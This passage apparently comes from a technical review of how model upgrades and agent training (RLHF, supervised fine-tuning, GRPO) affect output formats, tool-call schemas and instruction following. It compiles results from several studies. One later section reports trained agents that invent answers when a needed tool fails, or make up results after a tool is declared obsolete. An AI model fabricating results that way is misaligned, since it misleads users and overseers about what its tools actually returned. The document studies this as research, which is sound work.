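Much of that fall came from the model ignoring an instruction to think step by step. The March version followed it, in answers averaging 638 characters, but the June version's answers averaged 4 characters, about the length of "[No]". When Chen and colleagues ran the questions without the instruction, the March version scored only 60 percent. A general drift toward chattier answers cannot explain both the unrequested marks the June version added around its code and the requested reasoning it left out of its mathematics.

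Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse. Deployers have a narrower concern, which is whether their products still work. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that a change in behavior can break a finished product as thoroughly as a lost capability can, even if a different prompt would have worked.

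OpenAI did not disclose what it changed between March and June, so the study cannot identify the cause. Training in a forgiving coding harness, which Ronacher suspects in the Pi failures, is an unlikely cause for a chat model of that date. Output formats can apparently change between versions without such training, whatever caused the Pi failures.

### A newer model that kept to the instruction

Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) gives a contrary example from the same week as Ronacher's post, with one of the same models. Microsoft ran each of 15 tasks five times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five times with Sonnet 5 in its GitHub Copilot coding assistant, for a total of 150 runs. Twelve tasks were to design a cloud system, and three were to upgrade an existing project built on Microsoft's SharePoint Framework.

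One upgrade task specified version 1.22.0 of the framework, but Microsoft's documentation, which the models could consult, mentioned 1.22.1. Sonnet 4.6 installed 1.22.1 in all five runs, and Sonnet 5 installed 1.22.0 in all five. An output contract often requires the model to use the exact value it was given, as this task did. In the email task, for example, the model must copy the order number as the customer wrote it, even if another number looks more plausible.

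The five-to-none difference is unlikely to be luck, but it comes from a single task. Microsoft reports that Sonnet 4.6 attempted the right task in 60 percent of the 15 upgrade runs, against 100 percent for Sonnet 5. Five of Sonnet 4.6's six failures came from this one version number, and it failed once in the ten runs outside that task.

The newer model, Sonnet 5, did worse than Sonnet 4.6 on design. Each model completed 75 percent of its design runs. On the nine tasks where both produced usable work, a language model judged that Sonnet 4.6 met 90 percent of the criteria for following established patterns and conventions, and Sonnet 5 met 78 percent. These criteria concern design quality rather than format, so the results neither support nor weaken the claim that newer models break output contracts.

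The two reports on Sonnet 5 are consistent because they involve different tasks. In one, the prompt plainly stated a version number, and the model only had to use it instead of a number in the documentation. In the other, Pi's schema required the model to stop after two fields, at the end of a long string and far into a session. A model can get better at the first task while getting worse at the second, so an overall score for "instruction following" could rise while a particular tool broke more often.

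### What else changes in an upgrade

Users who notice a decline tend to blame the model, but Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows how misleading that can be. In the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude had become worse at coding. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in its own products:

| Change | In effect (2026) | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
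| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn in sessions resumed after an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
| Instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 3 percent drop on one coding evaluation |

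InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the changes did not alter the model weights, and developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's programming interface saw no difference. Because each change reached different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a broad and erratic decline. Anthropic's staff and tests could not reproduce the problems at first.

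Anthropic added the instruction to be brief to Claude Code's system prompt on the same day it released Opus 4.7. Anyone who compared Opus 4.7 in Claude Code that week with their notes on its predecessor from the week before would have been comparing two system prompts as well as two models. Anthropic separated the two effects by removing lines of the prompt one at a time and rerunning its evaluations on both models. An outside developer cannot do that with a prompt the provider controls.

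The complaints were about the quality of the work, not schemas, and the changes had ended before Ronacher's tests, so they do not explain the Pi failures. But in those tests, removing Opus 4.8's past reasoning from the session halved the rate of invented fields, whereas in Claude Code, losing past reasoning made the models forgetful. Past reasoning in a session evidently affects how a model uses tools, sometimes for the worse. If a newer model reasons at greater length by default, that setting could account for some of the increase in malformed calls.

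Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Sonnet 5.5*, lists the default reasoning effort as high for Sonnet 5.5 and medium for Opus 5.5, so a developer who changes only the model's name may also change how much it reasons. The Microsoft comparison has this weakness. Its author confirmed in reply to a reader that each model ran at its default level. In the design tasks, Sonnet 5 used 12 times as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6 at the median, so the two models were clearly not working under similar conditions.

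Upgrading sometimes takes more than changing the model's name in the code. Cornelißen reports that Sonnet 5.5 came with five changes that break existing requests, so developers had to rewrite part of their own software to adopt it. If an output contract then fails, the fault may lie in the rewritten code. The reporting system has a similar complication, because the team was adding data services at about the time it changed models.

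Providers also disclose too little for outsiders to tell these causes apart. SitePoint, a site for web developers, collected complaints about Sonnet 4.5 and stressed that they came from forum discussions rather than controlled tests. It added that developers could not tell whether a regression came from the model, changes to its system prompt, or both.

By these standards, Ronacher's comparison is the most informative of the upgrade cases from 2025 and 2026. It kept the harness and tool schema fixed and varied the session history and strict mode separately. In the 2023 study, Chen and colleagues also controlled conditions carefully, calling dated versions of each model directly with the same prompts, the default system prompt and little randomness. Both designs make it likely that the difference lies on the provider's side.

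Deployers cannot narrow down the cause much further. As with the benchmarks, any part of the training may have changed between versions. The provider may also have changed the hidden text that its servers produce from tool definitions. Outsiders can compare copies of an open model from before and after agentic training, but they cannot do this with Claude or GPT.

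## Why might training for one skill weaken another?

In two controlled studies from 2025, reinforcement learning left a model's other abilities almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning often damaged them badly. When agent training uses reinforcement learning, these results are evidence against the simplest explanation for broken formats, which is that the training overwrites the model's earlier skills. Three other explanations remain plausible, and each predicts a different pattern of format errors.

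| Explanation | What training does | Expected pattern of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Overwrites the ability | The right format is rare under any prompt |
| Suppression | Makes the model treat the request as another kind of task | The right format returns with a clearer prompt or examples |
| Missing pressure | Rewards clean and faulty outputs equally | Errors survive where the training software tolerated them |
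| Stronger habit | Makes one trained format more likely everywhere | Errors resemble the trained format and are worst in similar schemas |

None of the experiments below reports results for a strict output format separately, so they test the explanations only indirectly.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the loss of other abilities that comes with training a model to be helpful or safe. The term doesn't specify a cause. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), who used the term early on in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, measured a tax even without training. They placed 14 fictional conversations with a helpful assistant, about 4,600 words long in total, before each request. Large models performed about as well with this prompt as without it, but small ones did worse, presumably because the prompt confused them. The prompt did not change the models' weights,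 so the small models cannot have lost any abilities. A lower score after alignment is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost an ability.

The best-known tax from training appeared in InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, fine-tuned it on demonstrations and then applied RLHF. Scores on several public tests fell. To repair them, the researchers maximized this combined objective:

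$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \pi^{RL}}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{pretrain}}\left[\log \pi^{RL}(x)\right]$$

The first two terms are the usual RLHF objective, a reward minus a KL penalty. The log ratio, averaged over the new model's responses, is the KL divergence of the new model, $\pi^{RL}$, from the supervised one, $\pi^{SFT}$. With $\beta = 0.02$, the value in InstructGPT, the penalty is mild. It subtracts $0.02 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.05$ from the reward for a response that has become ten times as likely. The last term, with weight $\gamma = 27.8$, rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text from its original training data.

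The table shows scores for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when the prompt included worked examples. In the bottom three tests, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to fixed options, so it did not have to write anything.

| Test | How the model answered | GPT-3 | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | Wrote an answer | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
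| DROP (reading) | Wrote an answer | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (reading) | Wrote an answer | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English | Wrote an answer | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| WSC (pronouns) | Wrote an answer | 79.8 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | Fixed options | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SST (sentiment) | Fixed options | 94.4 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| RTE (inference) | Fixed options | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

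RLHF lowered all five scores for written answers by 7 to 18 points. Of the three scores for choosing among fixed options, one fell by 3 points, one stayed the same and one rose by 10. This suggests that RLHF disrupted how the model wrote short answers more than what it knew, although the tests also differ in difficulty.

The reading tests resemble output contracts. In SQuADv2, the prompt told the model to answer "Not in background" when the passage didn't contain the answer, much as the email task requires `null` for a missing order number. Extra words also lowered the score. For example, one DROP question asks which age group had the second most people, and the correct answer is "25 to 44". "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" is just as correct, but only 3 of its 12 words match, so it would score 0.4 out of 1 on simple word overlap. The researchers also cut each output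 at its first line break, so an introduction on its own line would have left no answer to score.

Added words cannot fully explain the lower scores. The pronoun test accepted any answer that contained the right name, and its score still fell by 14 points, though it has only 104 questions. On SQuADv2, the RLHF model also stayed far below GPT-3 when given worked examples, which raised its score from 43.7 to 52.0.

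The same training made the models better at following explicit constraints. Human raters found that InstructGPT models followed instructions such as a two-paragraph limit more often than GPT-3 did. A model can evidently get better at obeying stated limits while getting worse at tests that require a short answer in a fixed form.

Strengthening the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to the supervised model, did not remove the tax. When Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the reward fell sharply and the reading scores still did not fully recover. The scores recovered only when the model also kept training on pretraining data, with a weight of 20 or more.

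Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, found a cheaper remedy that they could apply after training. They first followed the tax as it developed in a small open model, OpenLLaMA-3B. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept falling, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. Stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights and training fewer parameters all reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. The best trade-off generally came from averaging the weights from before and after RLHF:

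$$\theta_{avg} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the weights before RLHF, $\theta$ are the weights after it, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. A refined version used different values of $\alpha$ for the early, middle and late layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, another open model, this version raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. It also raised the share of responses that a GPT-4 judge preferred to GPT-4's own from 8.1 to 9.3 percent.

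A developer with access to the weights could try the same averaging on a model that has started breaking a format after agent training. Even if this worked, it would not show why the model broke the format, because averaging could restore a lost ability or weaken a new habit.

### Reinforcement learning forgets less

Catastrophic forgetting is the overwriting of earlier learning. It happens because a model uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change that helps with one can harm another. If this is how agent training makes models worse at keeping strict output formats, then reinforcement learning should cause forgetting, because it is a large part of agent training.

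Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested this on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained copies of it on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. To compare the methods at equal skill on the new task, they trained dozens of models with different settings. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including IFEval.

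Scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly constant as the new skill improved under reinforcement learning, but they fell under supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics. In the tool-use experiment, the supervised models kept some of their old abilities at first, then lost them rapidly as they approached their best tool-use accuracy.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same contrast with larger models and different tasks. They trained models on IFEval-style constraints, general-knowledge questions from the MMLU test, or Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers must be combined to reach a target. The supervised examples came from a larger Llama model. Each pair of figures in the table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

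| Trained on | Model | Supervised: gain / loss | Reinforcement learning: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| IFEval | Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| MMLU | Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Countdown | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Countdown | Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

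Both teams attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning outputs the model has just produced during training. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty and found similar results in all but one setting, the Llama models trained on IFEval. A simpler reinforcement learning algorithm also caused little forgetting, as did supervised fine-tuning when the model generated fresh examples at the start of each pass through the data. Examples generated only once, before training began, did not prevent forgetting as well.

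*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, uses the two directions of the KL divergence to explain why supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change a model differently. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples come from a target distribution. Training raises the probability of each one, even if the model would almost never have written it, and this lowers the probability of other outputs. In reinforcement learning, the examples come from the model, so training only changes the probability of outputs it already produces.

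Shenfeld and colleagues make this precise for rewards of 0 or 1. Let $p(y)$ be the original probability of output $y$, and let $S$ be the set of successful outputs. Among all distributions that always succeed, the closest to the original in KL divergence is

$$q(y) = \begin{cases} p(y)/p(S) & \text{if } y \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning provably converges to the successful policy closest to the original model, among those the model can represent. That policy divides the original probability of each successful output by the same number, so the ratio between any two of these probabilities stays the same.

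Suppose a model answers the support email with the bare object 90 percent of the time, with an introduction and the correct object 5 percent of the time, and wrongly the other 5 percent. A verifier accepts any output that contains the correct object. After ideal training, 94.7 percent of outputs are the bare object and 5.3 percent include the introduction. The ratio is still 18 to 1, so a reward that ignores the format does not teach the model to add introductions.

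Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not exactly meet the conditions of the proof, but their experimental results are still consistent with it. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96 percent in a toy problem with images of digits. In the toy problem, the researchers could also construct correct training labels that were as close as possible to the original model's outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

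If the same holds for large commercial models, reinforcement learning on agent tasks is unlikely to make them lose the ability to write bare JSON. Supervised fine-tuning is a more likely cause, especially when the training data is another model's transcripts.

These studies do not clear reinforcement learning completely, for several reasons:

- The reinforcement learning runs used language models with at most 8 billion parameters and one fairly narrow task at a time.
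- IFEval was one score in an average, which could hide a decline in format-following.
- Shenfeld and colleagues graded tool use by extracting calls with a text pattern, so unwanted text around a correct call did not lower the score.
- In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model did at the start. Long sessions with unfamiliar tools might be such a case.

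The two teams also disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting.

InstructGPT's results may seem to contradict both studies. On SQuADv2, a supervised version of the model scored 65.9 and the RLHF version 52.0, so reinforcement learning did more damage. The type of reward could explain the apparent conflict. A verifier checks only the answer, but a reward model can give higher scores to a fuller style, which would train the model away from short answers.

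### Abilities that survive out of sight

A model can stop showing an ability that it still has. According to Chen and colleagues, *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes that this explains much apparent forgetting. In this account, a model that has learned many tasks must infer from the prompt which one to perform. Fine-tuning makes it infer the wrong one, and a carefully chosen prompt can recover the old behavior.

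Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how this could work:

$$P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}) \propto P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{task})\; P(\text{task})$$

Suppose a model must decide whether the support email calls for a record that software will read or a reply to a colleague, and the prompt is nine times as typical of requests for records as of requests for replies. If the model considers both tasks equally common, it will choose the record 90 percent of the time. If fine-tuning on conversations then makes replies seem nine times as common as records, the same prompt will produce the record only half the time, although the model can write it as well as before. A more explicit prompt, 81 times as typical of requests for records, would produce the record 90 percent of the time again. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an upgrade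 could break an old prompt and how a clearer one could fix it.

Chen and colleagues report what looks like an extreme case. Llama 3.1 8B originally won 41.6 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses. It won none after supervised fine-tuning on Countdown arithmetic puzzles, but 42.0 percent after reinforcement learning on the same puzzles. The fine-tuned model may have started answering every request as though it were a puzzle, since two passes through 10,000 puzzles are unlikely to have erased everything it knew about conversation. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that a little retraining can revive forgotten abilities, which would be surprising if training had destroyed them.

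Shenfeld and colleagues similarly warn that a "formatting mismatch between tasks" can look like a real loss on benchmarks. They therefore compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the supervised one 0.56, on a scale where 1 means that the relations between paragraphs are unchanged. Both had similar accuracy on the new task. Supervised fine-tuning therefore changed more than the style of the answers. That makes real damage more likely, although a model can represent text differently and still do the same tasks.

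Suppression would also make format errors depend on the context. An agent session full of file contents and tool results resembles agent training, so the model should be more likely to infer the trained task from it than from a short request. The invented fields Ronacher reported appeared in long sessions and never in fresh requests, which fits this pattern.

### Errors that cost nothing

Ronacher suspects that a forgiving training harness let the extra fields survive. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that both 2025 studies used, makes the effect of such a harness easy to work out. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group. In the usual form, the result, known as the advantage, is

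$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Suppose a model attempts a file edit four times. The first two attempts make correctly formatted calls with the right edit and succeed. The third has the right edit but adds an invented field to the call. The fourth makes a correctly formatted call with the wrong edit. A lenient harness drops the invented field and applies the third edit, while a strict one rejects the call and ends the attempt.

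| Attempt | Forgiving harness: score | Advantage | Strict harness: score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean call, right edit | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| Clean call, right edit | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +1 |
| Invented field, right edit | 1 | +0.58 | 0 | −1 |
| Clean call, wrong edit | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1 |

With the forgiving harness, the mean score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of $0.25 / 0.43 \approx 0.58$. Training therefore reinforces the malformed call as strongly as the clean ones. With the strict harness, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the malformed call has an advantage of −1.

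If the harness accepts malformed calls and they succeed as often as clean ones, training neither discourages nor encourages them. For example, if all four attempts in a group succeed, every score equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that group, however many invented fields the calls contain.

A forgiving training harness can therefore explain why an error survives training, but not where the error came from. In the Pi case, the older Claude models wrote calls without extra fields. Even if Anthropic's harness was forgiving, something else must have introduced those fields, perhaps supervised examples or experience with a tool that has more options.

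Training could make a format error more common if the error happened to be correlated with success. Suppose 10 percent of calls include an unauthorized `notes` field, and writing in it helps the model plan, so attempts with the field succeed 70 percent of the time and attempts without it 60 percent. By the formula for $q(y)$ above, ideal training would raise the share of calls with the field from 10 to about 11.5 percent, whereas training with a strict harness would have reduced it toward zero.

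Strict harnesses usually put less pressure on a model to keep the format than the table suggests. If the model can retry after a malformed call, it can still earn the full reward, minus any penalty for the extra step.

If the reward doesn't depend on a format, training may also change the model's use of that format by chance. Clay and colleagues trained models with random rewards, which carry no information about any behavior. On a wide range of prompts, this made the models' outputs more varied and their abilities worse. On a narrow set of mathematics prompts, it could improve performance, because the model already tended to answer correctly and so correct answers were rewarded most often. An ordinary reward also carries no information about a format it doesn't check. By analogy, broad training might slowly weaken a model's habit of using that format, although the KL penalty and the model's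 existing tendencies would counteract this.

### Habits that outweigh the prompt

Agent training may also make one format so habitual that the model uses it when the prompt specifies another. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, offers a mathematical reason to expect some carryover between contexts. When the model earns a reward for writing token $y$ in context $c'$, one part of the resulting update changes the score of every token $v$ in another context $c$ by

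$$\Delta z_v(c) = \eta\, \hat r\, \langle \phi(c), \phi(c') \rangle \left(\mathbf{1}[v = y] - \pi(v \mid c')\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\hat r$ is the reward after the KL penalty. The vectors $\phi(c)$ and $\phi(c')$ are the model's internal representations of the two contexts, and their inner product is large when the representations are similar. The last factor is positive only for the rewarded token, so that token gets the largest boost in every context with a similar representation, whether or not it is correct in that context.

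Tomihari found that different samples often have similar representations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the same direction. But this is only one part of the update. Tomihari argues that effective learning relies on another part, which depends on the context in more detail. The analysis did not test tool calls, so applying it to schemas is an inference.

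Suppose a model reaches a point in an edit call where it must choose between a closing brace and a comma. In its training harness, another field follows half the time, so the odds of a comma are 1 to 1. A new tool allows no more fields, and reading its schema in the prompt lowers the odds of a comma by a factor of 99, so the model wrongly writes a comma in 1 percent of calls. Further training in the old harness then raises the habitual odds to 9 to 1. If the schema still lowers the odds by the same factor, they become 9 to 99, and the error rate rises to about 8 percent.

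In this example, the model responds to the same schema as strongly as before, but the habit it has to overcome has grown stronger. A developer would see a newer model that ignores instructions more often, even though its ability to follow them is unchanged.

Training on one tool should carry over most to tools that look like it, which would help explain why OpenAI's Codex models used Pi's tool without adding fields. A company could therefore see more errors after making its tool resemble a popular one without matching it exactly.

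## What happens to output formats when models are trained as agents?

Agent training makes models much better at the tool format they practice on, but it can leave them poor at following a different one. In the clearest case, one of the twelve trained models in a study completed fewer tasks under a new tool schema after agent training than before it, while ten of the others improved. Elsewhere, reinforcement learning almost eliminated one way of calling tools but greatly improved formats that the reward depended on. Most of these changes look like habits from the training environment rather than lost abilities.

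### The same tools under a new schema

*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* comes closest to a direct test. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. The models acted by calling 13 tools. After training, the researchers changed the tool schema and updated the prompt to match, so the models still had the information needed to write correct calls.

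| Schema | The call that moves the agent to a drawer |
|---|---|
| Used in training | `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` |
| Renamed | `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` |
| Regrouped | `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` |

The regrouped schema also merged the 13 tools into five.

The researchers trained and tested each model in one of three harnesses. The sparse harness gave every tool a one-line description. The middle harness also listed, at each step, which tools would work. The rich harness added full instructions for each tool and a reminder of what the agent was carrying. The researchers used two reinforcement learning algorithms. GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit, while GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, also compares steps taken from the same situation.

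The table shows the percentage of the 274 test tasks that each model completed, averaged over three runs. In each pair, the first figure is for the training schema and the second is for the regrouped schema.

| Model and harness | Untrained, regrouped schema | Trained with GRPO | Trained with GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, sparse | 5.4 | 56.0 → 5.2 | 65.6 → 30.8 |
| 3B, middle | 5.2 | 61.7 → 24.3 | 83.2 → 56.4 |
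| 3B, rich | 14.6 | 69.7 → 60.9 | 82.1 → 71.0 |
| 7B, sparse | 13.5 | 55.6 → 2.7 | 81.0 → 33.2 |
| 7B, middle | 26.6 | 76.2 → 63.6 | 83.0 → 37.8 |
| 7B, rich | 35.8 | 77.9 → 53.0 | 86.9 → 69.6 |

Under the renamed schema, all twelve trained models beat their untrained versions. Under the regrouped schema, ten did, often by a wide margin, although they scored lower than they had under the original schema. The other two were trained with GRPO in the sparse harness. The 7B model's score on the regrouped schema fell from 13.5 percent before training to 2.7 percent after, and the 3B model's score barely changed.

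The researchers also counted malformed calls from the 7B model trained with GiGPO under the regrouped schema. The format was invalid in 81.2 percent of its calls in the sparse harness and 75.1 percent in the middle harness. In the rich harness, 95.7 percent of its calls had a valid format, although about a third of those were for something impossible at that moment.

Where the new schema required `ReceptacleControl`, the model from the sparse harness wrote the malformed calls `GoTo("countertop 1")`, `GoToLocation("shelf 1")` and `GoToDiningTable("diningtable 1")`. None of these tools exists in any of the schemas, but all of them follow the pattern of the training schema, in which each action has its own tool. The model from the middle harness sometimes wrote `navigate_to("countertop 1")`, using a value from the new schema as a tool name. It had apparently fitted part of the new schema into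 the old pattern. These errors suggest a mismatch with the trained format, and the changing names resemble the invented fields that Ronacher found in Claude's file edits.

These counts do not show that training made malformed calls more common, because the researchers give no such count for the untrained model. Although four-fifths of its calls were malformed, the trained model completed 33.2 percent of tasks, compared with 13.5 percent for the untrained model. It could do so because each episode allowed up to 50 turns. At that error rate, about nine calls in 50 have a valid format, which can be enough for a short task.

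The training penalized format errors, giving 10 points for a completed task and deducting 0.1 for each invalid action. This taught the models to write the training schema correctly, but because the schema never changed, it did little to teach them to check the schema before each call. Strict training may therefore not be enough to prevent failures like those in Pi, since a model trained in a harness that rejects every malformed call can still learn to write only one format reliably.

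The result was similar in WebShop, a simulated online store, where the researchers trained the 3B model with a general click tool and then split that tool into five. With GiGPO, the success rate fell from 54.7 to 33.5 percent in a sparse harness, but only from 65.3 to 61.9 percent in one that kept showing the product options already selected.

### Whether trained agents still use the documentation

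When a model follows a new schema poorly, developers naturally try to explain the schema better. This works for an untrained model. Moving Qwen2.5-7B from the sparse harness to the rich one raised its success rate on the original household schema from 7.4 to 29.0 percent.

The same change barely affected the 7B model trained with GRPO in the sparse harness, whose score went from 55.6 to 55.4 percent. Results on one type of task suggest that the model had not simply learned already what the instructions explain. To examine an object under a lamp, the agent has to hold the object and turn on the lamp, and the rich harness includes this explanation in the prompt. The untrained model completed 18 percent of these tasks, while the trained model completed none, even with the solution in its prompt. A copy trained in the rich harness from the start completed 86 percent.

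This was the worst case. The added instructions raised the score of the 3B model trained with GRPO by 3.6 points and that of the 7B model trained with GiGPO by about one. The 3B model still scored well below a copy trained with the instructions in place, while the 7B model was only 4.7 points below its copy. Developers who cannot retrain a model may therefore find that clearer documentation helps less than it did with an older model.

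Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, tested more directly whether trained agents act on tool descriptions or on familiar names. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 examples of location queries and simple calculations, once with SFT and once with GRPO. The GRPO reward covered both the answer and its format. They then changed the tools in ways that neither model had seen in training:

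- They replaced the key `arguments` in each call with a variant such as `args` or `parameters`. Both models coped well.
- They kept a familiar tool name but rewrote its description to forbid using the tool. The SFT model often called it anyway.
- They replaced meaningful names with random ones such as `Tool_2A3D`, so that only the description showed what a tool did. The SFT model again made many wrong calls.

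The GRPO model also got worse in the last two tests, but it consistently made fewer wrong calls and kept more of its accuracy than the SFT model. The difference was just as clear when a tool returned a notice that it was obsolete, along with the name of a replacement. The GRPO model switched immediately, while the SFT model tended to carry on as if the call had succeeded and make up a result.

In the forbidden-tool test, the untrained model's accuracy was 29.8 points below the baseline with unchanged tools. The gap was 67.7 points after 200 steps of SFT and 50.4 after 800. It may have grown partly because the untrained model had less accuracy to lose. Lv and colleagues describe robustness as declining with more training, but on this test it partly recovered between 200 and 800 steps.

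These results agree with the 2025 studies in which supervised fine-tuning (SFT) damaged other abilities more than reinforcement learning did. Lv and colleagues suggest that SFT taught the model to ignore feedback because every demonstration showed a successful call. The GRPO model encountered errors during training and lost reward when it did not respond to them.

But the content of the SFT examples mattered a great deal. Lv and colleagues also trained on a set in which 30 percent of the examples contained altered tool names, unexpected replies or errors with no way around them. After 800 steps, the accuracy gap in the forbidden-tool test was 4.1 points instead of 50.4. Altering only the tool names and descriptions reduced the gap to 14.9 points. Much of the harm from ordinary SFT therefore came from training on examples in which the tools never changed.

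Agent training can also affect rules about content, such as writing `null` when an order number is missing. Lv and colleagues tested a similar situation, in which a necessary tool fails permanently and the model should say that the task cannot be done. The untrained model did so in 12.2 percent of cases, but after SFT the rate was never above 0.3 percent. The GRPO model usually acknowledged the error and then invented an answer.

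Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards designed as if every problem had a solution. A model might follow an explicit rule such as "write `null`" more reliably than an unstated expectation that it will give up. But a developer who upgrades to a more agentic model has good reason to test it on inputs with missing information.

### Habits from the training environment

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports the most complete loss of a format: one version of its model, Evon, stopped making parallel tool calls. Evon has 32 billion parameters and was built for English and Indian languages. After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used reinforcement learning to make two separate versions, one of which the company Gnani.AI released. The unreleased version, which had extra rewards for following instructions in Indian languages, was the one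 that stopped making parallel calls.

A parallel call is two or more calls in one message. Suppose a customer writes about both a double charge and a broken login. A support system might expect two `file_ticket` calls together, one for billing and one for technical support. These are the unreleased version's scores on BFCL, a test of tool calling:

| What the request needs | Before reinforcement learning | After |
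|---|---|---|
| Several calls in one message | 69.5 | 0.5 |
| Several calls in one message, with a choice of tools | 80.0 | 0.5 |
| One call | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| One call, with a choice of tools | 81.0 | 93.0 |
| A conversation over several turns | 34.0 | 58.0 |
| Overall | 53.8 | 51.2 |

The model became better at single calls and long interactions but almost entirely stopped making parallel calls. The overall score fell by less than three points, which on its own would suggest a slight general decline.

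The model had learned a new habit of making one call and waiting for the result. Its calls still parsed correctly, and in 95 of the 96 cases that Raj and colleagues examined, it made the missing call in the next turn. A model that had lost the ability to make the second call would have left it out or got it wrong. Raj and colleagues traced the habit to a training environment that always returned a result after a call, so waiting worked in every training task.

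How much this matters depends on the harness. A harness that runs a loop will get both tickets, one turn later than before, but one that reads a single message and closes the case will lose the second ticket.

Raj and colleagues do not report whether telling the model to make both calls at once would bring back the old behavior. More reinforcement learning might not easily restore it, because at a rate of 0.5 percent, a group of eight attempts has only about a 4 percent chance of containing a parallel call ($1 - 0.995^8 \approx 0.04$), so there would rarely be one to reward.

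The released version became worse at a different convention, answering in the required language. Raj and colleagues gave it passages and questions in Indian languages, to be answered in the same language. Before reinforcement learning, 8.7 percent of its answers were in English, and afterwards 91.7 percent were. No reward depended on the language of the answer, but outputs in English received 0.17 more reward on average, so training favored them. Accuracy rose among the few answers still in the right script, which suggests that the model could read the passages as well as before. The unreleased version, which was trained with a reward for using the right language, answered in English 15.3 percent of the time.

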